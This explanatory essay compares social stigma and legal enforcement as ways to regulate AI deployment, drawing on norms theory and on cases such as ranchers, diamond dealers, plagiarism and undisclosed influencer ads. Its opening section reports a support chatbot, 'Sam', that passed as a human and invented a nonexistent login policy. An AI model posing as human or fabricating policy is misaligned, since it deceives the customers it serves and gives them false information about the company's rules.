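# Social stigma and legal enforcement as ways of shaping how AI is developed and deployed

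## What are social stigma and legal enforcement, and how does each change behaviour?

Social stigma and legal enforcement are two ways a society discourages people from breaking its rules. Stigma works through the disapproval of other people, who may stop buying from, working for or praising a wrongdoer. Legal enforcement works through the state, which can impose fines, issue orders and award damages. Both support most important rules, but the balance varies a good deal between fields. In artificial intelligence (AI), the balance is still unsettled, partly because many practices are only a few years old.

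Passing off a chatbot as a person is one such practice. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. When they asked customer support about it, an email from "Sam" blamed a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the story spread quickly among programmers and that users were said to be cancelling their subscriptions. Some complained about the lack of transparency, and a co-founder apologised on Reddit. The company took three hours to post a correction, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, and by then the story was already going viral.

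Anysphere's users put pressure on the company within days, but the state can also act against this kind of conduct. *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS, reports that American state attorneys general now use long-standing consumer-protection and advertising laws against AI products. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how courts, regulators and insurers have made businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented. Deceptive deployment means using AI in a way that misleads people about whether AI is involved or about what it does, and the Cursor case involved both.

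### Norms, stigma and law

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. On her account in *The Grammar of Society*, people must know that the rule exists and applies to their situation, and they must prefer to follow it provided that two expectations hold. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it (see also Bicchieri and Sontuoso, *Game theoretic accounts of norms*).

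A manager who labels her company's support bot as a bot is following a social norm if she does so because other firms label theirs and because customers and colleagues would otherwise think badly of her. If she learns that most of her rivals give their bots human names and photographs, she has less reason to comply.

This conditionality distinguishes a social norm from a habit or a private moral belief. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, so tooth-brushing is a habit even though nearly everyone does it. A private moral belief is also unconditional, but for a different reason. A manager who thinks deception is wrong in itself will label the bot whatever her rivals do. All three may look alike from the outside. To tell them apart, Bicchieri suggests asking a truthful person whether he would still tell the truth in a world where people systematically lied. If he answers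 that it would be stupid to, he has been following a social norm, perhaps without knowing it.

In the regulation of conduct, stigma is the disapproval that attaches to a person or organisation once others know they have broken a norm, and that causes them to lose standing, work or customers. The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Stigma* defined the term more broadly, as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting". He counted disability, race and religion among its sources, along with blemishes of character such as dishonesty, which people infer from someone's known record. Only the blemishes of character matter for regulating conduct.

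Goffman observed that an attribute discredits its bearer only when it conflicts with a stereotype of what that bearer should be. Giving a bot a human name may therefore do no harm to a video game maker but a great deal to a counselling service. Goffman also distinguished the discredited, whose failing others already know about, from the discreditable, whose failing is not yet known. Anysphere was discreditable while Sam's answers were good enough to pass, and one bad answer discredited it.

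Legal enforcement consists of the penalties, orders or liability that a state imposes under a binding rule. *Declining Moral Standards and the Role of Law* uses the legal scholar Robert Cooter's definitions of law as an obligation backed by a state sanction and morality as an obligation backed by a social sanction. The sanction has to be real to change behaviour. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Such a country has no effective norm against bribery and little enforcement of the law.

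*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms by patterns of social approval and disapproval, and classes laws as one kind of explicit norm, meaning a norm that people can state in words. This is a reasonable way to study how people or chatbots learn what is appropriate, but it is less useful for comparing stigma with law because it groups together two sanctions that come from different sources and require different evidence.

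### Who imposes the cost

A company that breaks a rule may face several kinds of consequences at once. The people who impose them need to know different things before they act.

| Who imposes the cost | Form it takes | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The wrongdoer's own conscience | Guilt | Only what they did and what they believe is right |
| Peers | Gossip, censure, exclusion | That the breach happened and who was behind it |
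| Customers | Lost sales | That the breach happened, and where else to buy |
| Employers | Dismissal, refusal to hire | Which individual was responsible |
| Investors | Dearer capital, or none | That the breach will cost the company money, or offends their own principles |
| The state | Fines, orders, damages | Enough evidence to prove that someone broke a particular rule |

The entries for conscience and peers follow McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey of the field. People can feel guilt even when nobody observes them. Disapproval hurts only when the wrongdoer believes that others have formed an opinion of the conduct, so a wrongdoer can avoid it by keeping the conduct secret. McAdams and Rasmusen place shame in between: a person can feel it on learning that a friend would condemn some act, even if the friend never finds out who did it. A company has no feelings,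 so guilt and shame can influence it only through the managers and staff who make its decisions, and each of them may feel little when many people share a decision.

McAdams and Rasmusen also warn that a lost sale does not always express a moral judgement. Much of what looks like a norm is a convention, a regularity that rests on self-interest alone. A seller, for example, may keep its quality high simply because a good reputation brings later profits. Moral disapproval and self-interest are hard to separate in the Cursor case. One customer told Goldman that she had stopped using Cursor's agent because it was not working and support kept sending the same canned reply, not to punish the company. The reported cancellations are therefore only weak evidence of how much users minded the false identity, since the same users also had a login fault and an invented policy to complain about.

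When a company deploys AI deceptively, the harder condition to meet is that people know about it. A mistake revealed that Sam was a bot. A more competent bot under the same name might have gone unnoticed for years, and customers would have had nothing to disapprove of. State investigators have an advantage because they can demand internal records, but they usually need a reason to start looking.

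### When breaking a rule pays

These costs fit into one inequality. A person or company complies when

*G* ≤ (*p* × *F*) + (*q* × *S*) + *g*

where *G* is the gain from the breach, *p* the probability of a legal penalty and *F* its size, *q* the probability of exposure and *S* the social loss that exposure brings, and *g* is guilt. No probability multiplies guilt, since the wrongdoer always knows.

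The legal term, *p* × *F*, is the expected penalty. It comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which appeared again in a later collection as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility (the satisfaction they can expect from it on average) exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. If the offence yields an income *Y* and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum *f*, expected utility is

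*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, the income less the expected penalty.

To see how the terms combine, suppose (with invented numbers) that a company would gain 100 by passing off its support bot as human staff. It faces a 5% chance of a fine of 400, an expected cost of 20, and a 30% chance of exposure that would cost it 200 in lost business, an expected cost of 60. Guilt adds 10. The total deterrent is 90, so the company would still come out ahead by 10.

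Any one of the following changes would close the gap, with everything else left as it was.

| Term | In the example | Compliance becomes the better choice at |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fine | 5% | 7.5% |
| Size of the fine | 400 | 600 |
| Chance of exposure | 30% | 35% |
| Loss on exposure | 200 | 234 |
| Guilt | 10 | 20 |
| Gain from the breach | 100 | 90 |

The social term needs to grow by only a sixth, whereas the legal term has to grow by half, because the social term starts out three times as large. That gap depends on the starting values, so it doesn't show that stigma is the better tool in general. How large each term must be also depends on the others. With no social loss and no guilt, a 5% chance of a fine would deter only if the fine were 2,000. With no law, the loss from exposure would have to be 300.

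The inequality treats the legal and social terms as separate, but in practice they often move together, because fines make news and scandals attract investigators. Suppose the regulator raises the chance of a fine from 5% to 7%. That alone raises the total deterrent only to 98, so the breach is still profitable. But if each extra fine also exposes a breach that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the chance of exposure rises to 32% and the total reaches 102.

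There are other simplifications. The size of *S* depends on how many others comply, and a new law can strengthen or weaken the norm beside it. Attitudes to risk also matter. In Becker's model, raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same percentage if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in which probability usually had the larger effect. Those estimates may not carry over to companies, since a board weighing a fine is in a very different position from a burglar.

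### How the two mechanisms compare

In *Law versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, Shavell (2001) compared law and morality by their costs to society and their effectiveness, which depends on the size and likelihood of sanctions and on who has what information. The same approach works for comparing stigma with legal enforcement, though several of the differences between them are less clear than they first appear.

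Social disapproval usually takes effect faster than legal enforcement. Anysphere had a public crisis within hours, while a legislature would have needed months just to draft a rule. The difference is smaller when an existing law already covers the new conduct, as consumer-protection law often does, but investigation and trial still take time.

Stigma needs no public budget, but it burdens the people who apply it. A programmer who cancels a useful subscription on principle loses the tool, so each customer has some reason to leave the protest to others. Legal enforcement requires public spending. By Becker's figures, the United States spent more than $3 billion of public money on police and courts in 1965. Separate estimates, covering only seven major felonies such as robbery and burglary, put average spending at about $500 for each reported offence and about $2,000 for each person arrested.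 Fines cost society little beyond the expense of collecting them, since one party's loss is another's revenue, but catching offenders is expensive. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, which limits how far a state can raise fines to make up for catching fewer offenders.

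Law can also be far more precise than a social norm. A norm against tricking customers does not settle whether a small grey label is enough disclosure, or whether a bot may have a first name. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a rule that is easier to check. From 1 January 2027, a business must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back. Because the rule is so specific, however, a business can meet the time limit and still mislead customers in ways the rule does not cover.

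The weakest point of stigma is probably that it is hard to keep in proportion to the harm. A court can scale a penalty, but nobody sets the total when thousands of people each decide separately how to react. Goffman noticed that people tend to infer many other faults from the original one, so if a company misnamed a bot, customers may also doubt its security and its accounts. Stigma also has no fixed end. Goffman observed that a person who corrects a failing often ends up with a record of having corrected it rather than a clean record. Stigma can also do too little, because some offenders do not care what their critics think.

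The law provides due process, meaning notice of the charge, a chance to answer the evidence and a right of appeal, while disapproval can follow from an accusation alone. These safeguards are a large part of why law is slow and expensive. McAdams and Rasmusen point out that esteem depends on what others believe a person did, not on what the person actually did, so people who behave well may still face disapproval and a skilful deceiver may have an undeserved good reputation.

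Disapproval crosses borders easily, at least where people share the norm. Legal powers are mostly territorial, though a state can often act against a foreign company that serves people on its soil. Italy, for instance, fined the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika under European data-protection law (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Sometimes a person faces both stigma and legal enforcement. The philosopher Rob Reich, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), recalls a researcher who edited human embryos after scientists had adopted a moratorium on the practice. Other scientists ostracised him immediately, journals would not publish him, and the Chinese government later imprisoned him. In 2022, Reich thought almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom the profession had ostracised over a model.

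A bot that poses as a person mainly harms the customers who deal with it, and they can leave. Some AI development could instead cause third-party harm, which falls on people who do not buy from, work for or invest in whoever causes it. The concern centres on frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. Where no statute requires it, a framework is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that creates no new legal duty. Such a promise does not change the expected fine, but it may raise the social loss from a breach, because outsiders can hold the company to a stated standard. Reich objected that company codes leave bad practices elsewhere unchanged unless the whole industry or profession adopts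 them.

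## When do norms hold without legal enforcement?

Norms can hold without legal enforcement when members of a group notice breaches, agree that they are breaches, and can make the offender worse off without losing much themselves. Cattle ranchers, diamond dealers, comedians and chefs have kept order largely in this way. The expected legal penalty in these groups is close to zero, so disapproval and conscience have to outweigh almost the whole gain from a breach.

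### Four groups that police themselves

Residents of Shasta County, in northern California, settled disputes over stray cattle the same way whether or not the law made the owner pay for the damage. The legal scholar Ellickson (1986) reported this in *Of Coase and Cattle*, based on 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners, and a search of court files. The law makes owners pay for damage by straying cattle in "closed range", but in "open range" they generally owe nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land. Residents thought owners should answer for their animals everywhere, and that victims should put up with small losses. In most years nobody sued over straying livestock. Many economists had assumed that neighbours in such disputes bargain from their legal rights. Ellickson admitted that his sample probably had too many cooperative people in it, so relations may have been somewhat less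 neighbourly than he found.

Diamond dealers have a far more formal system. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers often sell on credit, and they can make a binding sale with a few spoken words. Members must take their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who receive about 150 a year. About 85% of these settle during compulsory conciliation. A New York court could take three years, and it would rarely compensate a dealer for business lost while waiting.

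Copyright applies to jokes, but Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, could not find any copyright suits between rival comedians. Most of the 19 working comics they interviewed thought lawsuits were too expensive and too hard to win. Copyright protects the wording of a joke but not the idea, so a thief can get around it by rewriting the joke. The comedians' own norm protects ideas too. It is cruder than the law, because it gives the whole joke to the comic who thought of the premise, even if another supplied the punchline. The interviewees said that theft was uncommon, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

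Recipes have even less legal protection. Fauchart and von Hippel, in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, interviewed ten accomplished French chefs and analysed 94 questionnaires from chefs in the Michelin guide. They identified three norms: a chef should not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, should not pass on a colleague's secrets without permission, and should credit the inventor. To see whether chefs enforced these norms, the questionnaire asked about the last colleague they had helped with a recipe and the last they had refused. Chefs were more likely to refuse colleagues whom they expected to copy or to withhold credit. The result for passing on secrets was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fauchart and von Hippel acknowledge that some chefs may have thought worse of a colleague because they had refused him.

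### From gossip to exclusion

People settle most disputes in a private conversation. A Shasta landowner who finds a stray cow telephones its owner, and both treat the call as a favour. A comedian who thinks a rival has taken his joke will usually approach him, describe the similarities and say how long he himself has been telling it. Sometimes the rival realises that he took it without meaning to. If both invented it independently, one may drop it, or they may agree not to tell it on the same night.

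If talking fails, the victim tells other people. One Shasta resident deliberately spread word of a cattle owner's rudeness and got an apology. A famous French chef wrote a letter of reproach to a former employee who had presented the chef's recipes on television without naming him, and sent copies to colleagues.

The next step is to refuse to deal with the offender. Comedians decline to appear on the same bill as a known joke thief, and booking agents stop taking his calls. Chefs stop answering questions from someone who copies recipes. Nobody has to coordinate any of this, but the offender loses more as more people join in.

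Excluding someone completely usually requires an organisation. When a member of a diamond dealers' club loses an arbitration, the club keeps the ruling secret as long as he pays promptly. If he has not paid within ten working days, the club posts his picture in its rooms and informs the other exchanges in a world federation of twenty. It can also suspend or expel him. The arbitrators prefer suspension because an expelled dealer may feel he has nothing left to lose and take the club to court.

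Some people use force instead. Six Shasta landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. Violence between comedians is rare. None of the comedians Oliar and Sprigman interviewed had seen any, although several expressed some approval of it.

### Why anyone bears the cost of punishing

A comedian who refuses to share a bill with someone who steals jokes may lose a night's pay. Like Cursor's customers, he therefore has some reason to leave the punishment to others.

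The legal scholar Richard McAdams offered one solution in *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms* (1997). People want others to think well of them, and observers can think less of someone without effort or risk. A norm can therefore arise if most people approve or disapprove of the same conduct, if others are likely to notice it, and if everyone knows both of these things. Each person weighs the gain from a breach against the esteem they would lose. As more people comply, the remaining offenders stand out and lose more esteem. Esteem can also reward people who punish offenders in ways that take more effort or risk. For example, at a Los Angeles club in 2007, the comedian Joe Rogan publicly accused Carlos Mencia of stealing jokes, and most of the comics who joined the argument took Rogan's side.

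The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied what happens when punishers do lose something by punishing. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), he simulated a population in which a cheat gained 3 points and every other player lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to make the cheat lose 9. Successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. Players who never punished kept their 2 points and still benefited when others punished, so punishment tended to die out and cheating spread.

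Axelrod then added a "metanorm", which let players punish anyone who had seen someone cheat and done nothing. As before, the punisher lost 2 points and the punished player lost 9. A witness now does better by punishing the cheat whenever the chance of being punished for inaction is above 2/9, or about 22%. In Axelrod's runs, the norm survived if players were fairly willing to punish at the start. However, José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the model in 2005 and could get the opposite result by running it for longer or slightly changing its settings. Metanorms can sustain a norm, but the simulation doesn't show that they usually will.

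A study of Italian chefs suggests that social pressure can also discourage people from punishing violations. Todesco's *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens* summarises the study, in which Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona interviewed 23 chefs and then put hypothetical violations to 534 more. The chefs saw their peers' reaction as the main drawback of punishing, since colleagues might see the punishment itself as a breach. They were 17.2% less inclined to punish a violator with a good reputation and 18.4% more inclined to punish one whose restaurant was nearby.

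Self-interest probably explains part of that second result, because a nearby copier can take a chef's customers. It may also explain much of the enforcement in France, because a chef who refuses to share a recipe with a likely copier is protecting the recipe. Self-policing seems to depend more on punishments that also benefit the punisher than on public spirit or fear of metanorms.

### Six conditions

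Without the legal term, the inequality from the previous section becomes

*G* ≤ (*q* × *S*) + *g*

The chance of exposure, *q*, depends on whether others can see a breach and recognise it as one. The social loss, *S*, depends on how much the offender needs the group and how willing its members are to punish. If guilt, *g*, is weak, *q* and *S* must together be large enough to outweigh the gain, *G*. Each of these six conditions has failed in at least one of these groups.

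1. **Others can see the breach.** Comedians say that joke theft is more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where fewer of their peers are watching.
2. **People agree on what counts as a breach.** Between 2004 and 2006, four comedians told versions of the same joke about who would build a wall on the Mexican border. One accused another of stealing it, but anyone following the news could have thought of it.
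3. **Members meet repeatedly.** Shasta ranchers who let their herds roam the mountains in summer were less careful about neighbours' land. Ellickson suggests that this is because they had briefer and simpler relationships with the people their cattle bothered.
4. **Membership is valuable.** One rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, cared little what his neighbours thought. They reported him to the county cattlemen's association, but he was indifferent to its opinion as well. One neighbour finally sued and got $400, which Ellis's insurer paid.
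5. **Punishing is cheap.** Some club owners overlook joke theft when the thief brings in enough money.
6. **The gain from a single breach is modest.** Shasta residents disapprove of demanding money for trespass, but victims with unusually large losses are more likely to demand it anyway.

When people disagree about whether someone broke a norm, they may judge the person instead of the act. Marginal Revolution's *Which comics are accused of joke theft?* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study by Patrick Reilly, who found that comedians with commercial success but little respect from their peers were the most vulnerable to accusations in borderline cases.

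The third and sixth conditions are closely linked. Suppose that honouring a bargain costs each of two dealers *c*, that each gains *b* when the other honours it, and that after every deal there is a probability *π* that they will deal again. If both always honour their bargains, each can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *π*). A cheat gets *b* once, and then his partner stops cooperating. Honesty pays better when

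*π* > *c*/*b*

If honouring a bargain costs 20 and brings 100, a 20% chance of another deal is enough. If it costs 90, the chance must exceed 90%. Bernstein uses a similar model, from the economist Robert Sugden, and argues that diamond dealers meet its conditions. (Her article prints the minimum probability as *b*/*c*, which would be above one.) The calculation covers only one partner, but the club's noticeboard matters because cheating becomes much less attractive if other dealers hear of the breach and also refuse to trade.

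### Ostrom's wider test

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the harder problem of how communities share a pasture, fishery or irrigation system that any member could overuse. She compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and identified eight design principles. The four trades meet some of these principles better than others.

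| Ostrom's principle | How the four trades compare |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the group and the resource | The diamond club vets its members; comedy has no membership list |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Shasta neighbours share fence costs roughly according to how much livestock each keeps |
| Members can help change the rules | Diamond dealers elect their arbitrators; comedians and chefs have no rule-making body |
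| Monitors who are members or answer to them | Comedians on the same bill watch one another |
| Penalties that start small and rise | All four groups |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | Club arbitration for dealers; mostly conversation elsewhere |
| The state lets the group organise itself | New York courts uphold the dealers' agreement to arbitrate |
| Layers of organisation in larger systems | The diamond clubs' world federation enforces rulings across borders |

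Comedians and chefs do without several of these principles, probably because their task is simpler. A fishing village has to set a catch limit for each boat and revise it as fish stocks change, whereas comedians only have to avoid using each other's jokes, which requires no quotas or meetings.

Ostrom's cases also show how a group can pay for enforcement. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who fined violators kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to do the job even if he was not public-spirited.

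### Small, alike and close to a court?

One objection is that these groups are small and homogeneous, and that courts back them up. The point about homogeneity best fits the diamond trade, which Orthodox Jews long dominated. Jewish law already had rules for oral contracts and arbitration, and it barred Jews from taking each other to outside courts. Bernstein thinks a close community may be necessary for such a system to emerge, but not for it to last.

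Comedians are a counterexample to the idea that norms need a homogeneous group. There are roughly 3,000 in the United States, from many backgrounds, and many of them will never meet. Yet they developed a norm against joke theft from the 1960s onwards, after decades in which comics borrowed freely. They do have good information about one another's acts. Norms may not be the whole explanation. *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright*, a reply to Oliar and Sprigman, also points to the entertainment market, especially for record albums. Pham notes in *Standing Up for Stand-Up* that social media has changed the business since Oliar and Sprigman's study, so their view that the norms worked well may be out of date.

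The stronger objection is that these norms may hold partly because courts can enforce them. A diamond dealer who wins an arbitration can ask a New York court to confirm the award, which makes it enforceable as a court judgment. Dealers rarely need to, but the threat can still matter because a loser who expects to be forced to pay has less reason to hold out. In Shasta County, officials warned ranchers that the county might close the range if trespasses continued. One county supervisor told Ellis, a rancher, that he would support a closure unless Ellis built three miles of fence. Ellickson found that residents settled disputes the same way under either trespass rule, but this doesn't show that they would have behaved the same with no law at all. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of his later book, notes that Ellickson himself suggests in places that law affects informal order.

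Courts matter least to comedians and chefs. The French chefs could not recall anyone suing over a leaked recipe. But *Kitchen confidential?*, which reports a field experiment with more than 500 Italian chefs, concludes that norms do not fully replace other ways of protecting knowledge. Of the four groups, the diamond dealers trust each other with the largest sums, and they also have the most formal rules and the closest ties to the courts. This gives some reason to doubt that gossip alone would be enough when a single breach can be very profitable.

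### When an effective norm does harm

A group that can punish its members effectively can also misuse that power. After the Second World War, the diamond club refused to deal with Germans. An antitrust suit challenged the practice in 1951, and the club then added a bylaw warning members against restraint of trade.

In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that he published a price list that helped buyers see what diamonds were worth. The club also asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped. The campaign failed, and Rapaport later rejoined the club and became one of its arbitrators. Bernstein argues that exclusion works only when it gives the market useful information. Dealers want to know who fails to pay, but they had little reason to avoid Rapaport for publishing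 prices.

That limits how far a trade can abuse exclusion, but it does not protect outsiders. In most of the disputes above, the victim belonged to the group and could start the gossip. Customers who overpay for a diamond are outside the group and cannot, and the dealers who profit have little reason to punish each other on the customers' behalf.

Norms can also work against people with a good legal case. Ellickson found two trespass victims in his study area who had turned to lawyers after trying to settle informally. The law favoured both, but their neighbours still tended to describe them and the men whose cattle had trespassed as "bad apples" or "odd ducks".

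## What do plagiarism, undisclosed advertising and doping show?

Plagiarism, undisclosed advertising and doping all involve deception, whether a person presents someone else's work as their own, a paid endorsement as a sincere opinion or a drug-assisted performance as a natural one. All three carry formal penalties, although people sometimes cite them as conduct that disapproval alone keeps in check. Universities expel students, journals retract papers, regulators take advertisers to court and anti-doping bodies ban athletes for years. Many people still break these rules, mainly because few get caught.

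Many of these penalties come from a university or sports federation rather than from gossip or the state. They apply to people who accepted its rules when they joined, as the New York diamond club's penalties do. Advertising is the exception, because the duty to label a paid post comes from consumer and competition law.

### Plagiarism

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. It differs from copyright infringement, which means using protected material without the owner's permission. A student who hands in a page of Darwin under her own name plagiarises but does not infringe copyright, because the copyright has expired. Posting a new novel online without permission infringes copyright, but it is not plagiarism if the author is named. Handing in a bought essay is plagiarism even though the writer consented, because it deceives the examiner about who wrote it.

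The social and legal consequences of plagiarism can differ greatly, as they did for Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, then Germany's defence minister. In February 2011, volunteers on a public website compared his doctoral thesis with its sources and reported copied material on most of its pages. The University of Bayreuth revoked his doctorate, and he resigned about two weeks after the story broke. Prosecutors could pursue him only for copyright infringement. They identified 23 relevant passages and dropped the case after he paid €20,000 to charity.

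Most offenders are students, and many students admit to some form of cheating. Donald McCabe surveyed about 70,000 undergraduates on American campuses between 2002 and 2015. Some 39% admitted to cheating in tests and 62% to cheating on written work, though the second figure includes minor acts, such as copying a few sentences without a reference. Tracey Bretag and colleagues (2019) asked about 14,000 Australian students about more serious practices, such as getting someone else to write an assignment or sit an exam, and about 6% admitted to at least one. The reported rate depends heavily on how cheating is defined, and both surveys rely on students to report their own cheating truthfully.

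Vanja Pupovac and Daniele Fanelli (2015) pooled surveys of scientists and found that about 2% admitted to plagiarising, while about 30% said they knew of a colleague who had. Several people can know of the same offender, so the 30% is not an estimate of how many scientists plagiarise. Still, the gap suggests that more scientists plagiarise than admit to it.

Some American colleges rely on honour codes, under which students promise not to cheat, often sit exams unsupervised, and help judge classmates accused of breaking the code. McCabe and Linda Treviño (1993) surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges, some with codes and some without. Students at colleges with codes reported less cheating, but students' cheating was most closely related to how much they thought their peers cheated, as Bicchieri's account of conditional norms would predict. The survey can't show that the codes caused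 the difference, because colleges with codes tend to be small and selective, and students who have signed a pledge may be more reluctant to admit breaking it.

A severe penalty can also weaken an honour code. For generations, expulsion was the University of Virginia's only penalty for students found guilty of an honour offence. In 2022 its students voted to replace it with a two-semester suspension. One argument for the change was that students would not report or convict a classmate if expulsion was certain to follow. In terms of the inequality, the harsher penalty raised the loss on conviction but lowered the chance of conviction.

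Universities and journals detect copying mainly with software that compares a text with web pages, published papers and earlier essays. The software is much less effective against skilful paraphrases, translations, purchased essays and, more recently, essays written by AI. In 2022 England made it a crime to sell essay-writing services to students. The law applies only to the sellers, so disciplining students who use these services is left to universities.

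A retraction can lower the standing of a researcher's other work, even if nobody has questioned that work. Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared American biomedical scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones if the retraction involved misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference after an honest mistake. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) found a similar fall of about 7% a year in *The Retraction Penalty*, but no loss when researchers had reported the error themselves.

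These results suggest that scientists judge one another with some care, but they are weaker evidence about plagiarism in particular. When Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall (2012) classified 2,047 retracted papers in the life sciences, they attributed about 10% to plagiarism and 43% to fraud or suspected fraud. A scientist who invents data gives readers a practical reason to distrust his other results, whereas copied findings may be sound. Some of the lost citations may therefore reflect doubt about the findings rather than disapproval of the misconduct.

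### Undisclosed advertising

Influencers earn money by posting about products on social media. In the European Union, they must disclose any promotion that brings them revenue or another benefit, such as a free product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies the same principle and has told influencers to use clear labels such as "#ad".

Enforcement differs more than the rules do. The legal scholar Tristan Radtke points out that a public authority enforces the American rule, while private parties enforce the German one. For example, a German trade association sends influencers cease-and-desist letters. According to the regional media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, the association thinks any link to a brand needs a label even if nobody paid for it, and courts have disagreed about this. The regulator also warns that "#ad" may not be a clear enough label in Germany.

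Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) estimated in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* that 96% of sponsored posts on Twitter were not labelled as advertising. They collected just over 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands with large followings. Of these, 773,393 disclosed a sponsor. To find hidden advertisements among the rest, they trained a program to distinguish the language of labelled advertisements ("use code", "limited edition") from that of ordinary posts.

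The program classed 76% of the unlabelled posts it sorted as ordinary. It also made mistakes, which the researchers could measure on posts they had kept aside for testing. It correctly recognised 91.8% of ordinary posts, but it also classed 10.8% of advertisements as ordinary. If *a* is the true share of ordinary posts, then

0.760 = 0.918*a* + 0.108(1 − *a*)

which makes *a* about 80%. The remaining 20% or so amounts to about 19 million hidden advertisements, roughly 25 for every labelled one.

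The main weakness is that the program classifies posts by their language, not by whether anyone was paid, so an enthusiastic customer who shares a discount code may be counted as a paid promoter. To allow for such errors, Ershov and colleagues also trained a version deliberately biased towards finding fewer hidden advertisements. The estimated share of sponsored posts without a label was still 82%. That would mean about 3.5 million hidden advertisements, less than a fifth of the main estimate. The number of hidden advertisements is therefore quite uncertain, but most sponsored posts lacked a label on either estimate.

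Followers can't punish undisclosed advertising they don't notice. When the researchers showed active Twitter users real advertisements with the labels removed, 34% failed to recognise them as sponsored. The FTC has much the same problem because it learns of most cases through complaints. During the study period, it sent warning letters to famous influencers but fined none of them. It fined only one brand, the diet tea seller Teami, for $1 million. With one fine and millions of undisclosed posts, the expected penalty per post was close to zero.

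The FTC's guidance grew stricter over those years, but the average brand's share of unlabelled advertising fell only from 98% to 94%. Nine brands did respond strongly to a 2019 instruction to put the label at the start of a post, and also began labelling much more of their advertising. They were mostly older companies such as Disney and Best Buy. Younger brands with large followings were the least likely to disclose.

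European authorities used a different method and also found widespread breaches. In a coordinated check in 2024, the European Commission and consumer authorities from 22 member states, Norway and Iceland examined the posts of 576 influencers. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that 97% of them published commercial content but only 20% consistently labelled it. Authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation. The remaining 80% is not comparable with the 96% on Twitter, because the Europeans counted people, and an influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten would still count towards the 80%.

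Germany offers a test of stronger enforcement. In October 2016, its state media authorities announced that existing advertising law applied to social media and explained how to comply. Courts began fining influencers in 2017, including one fitness YouTuber who had to pay more than €10,000. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2021, draft) compares how influencers' Instagram posts changed after 2016 in Germany and in Spain, which made no such change to enforcement. It matches about 600 German influencers with 600 similar Spanish ones, drawn from 6,000 in each country. Any change that occurred only in Germany was probably due to the new enforcement.

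Many German influencers started labelling their advertisements. However, the published version, Ershov and Mitchell (2025), also found that sponsored content rose by 12% and that followers saw a larger share of undisclosed advertising. In Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires*, Mitchell says the proportion of unlabelled posts that were probably advertisements rose by 10%.

One plausible explanation is that once some advertisements carry labels, followers have more reason to trust a post without one, which makes an unlabelled advertisement more valuable. In the draft study, hidden advertisements gained likes relative to ordinary posts after the change. Mitchell also suggests that advertisers may have run more advertisements because each one attracted less attention. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right. It also doesn't show that enforcement was useless, because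 followers could recognise the advertisements that now had labels. In other work that Ershov and colleagues cite, 40% to 60% of German influencers' sponsored posts were undisclosed, compared with 88% in a small American sample.

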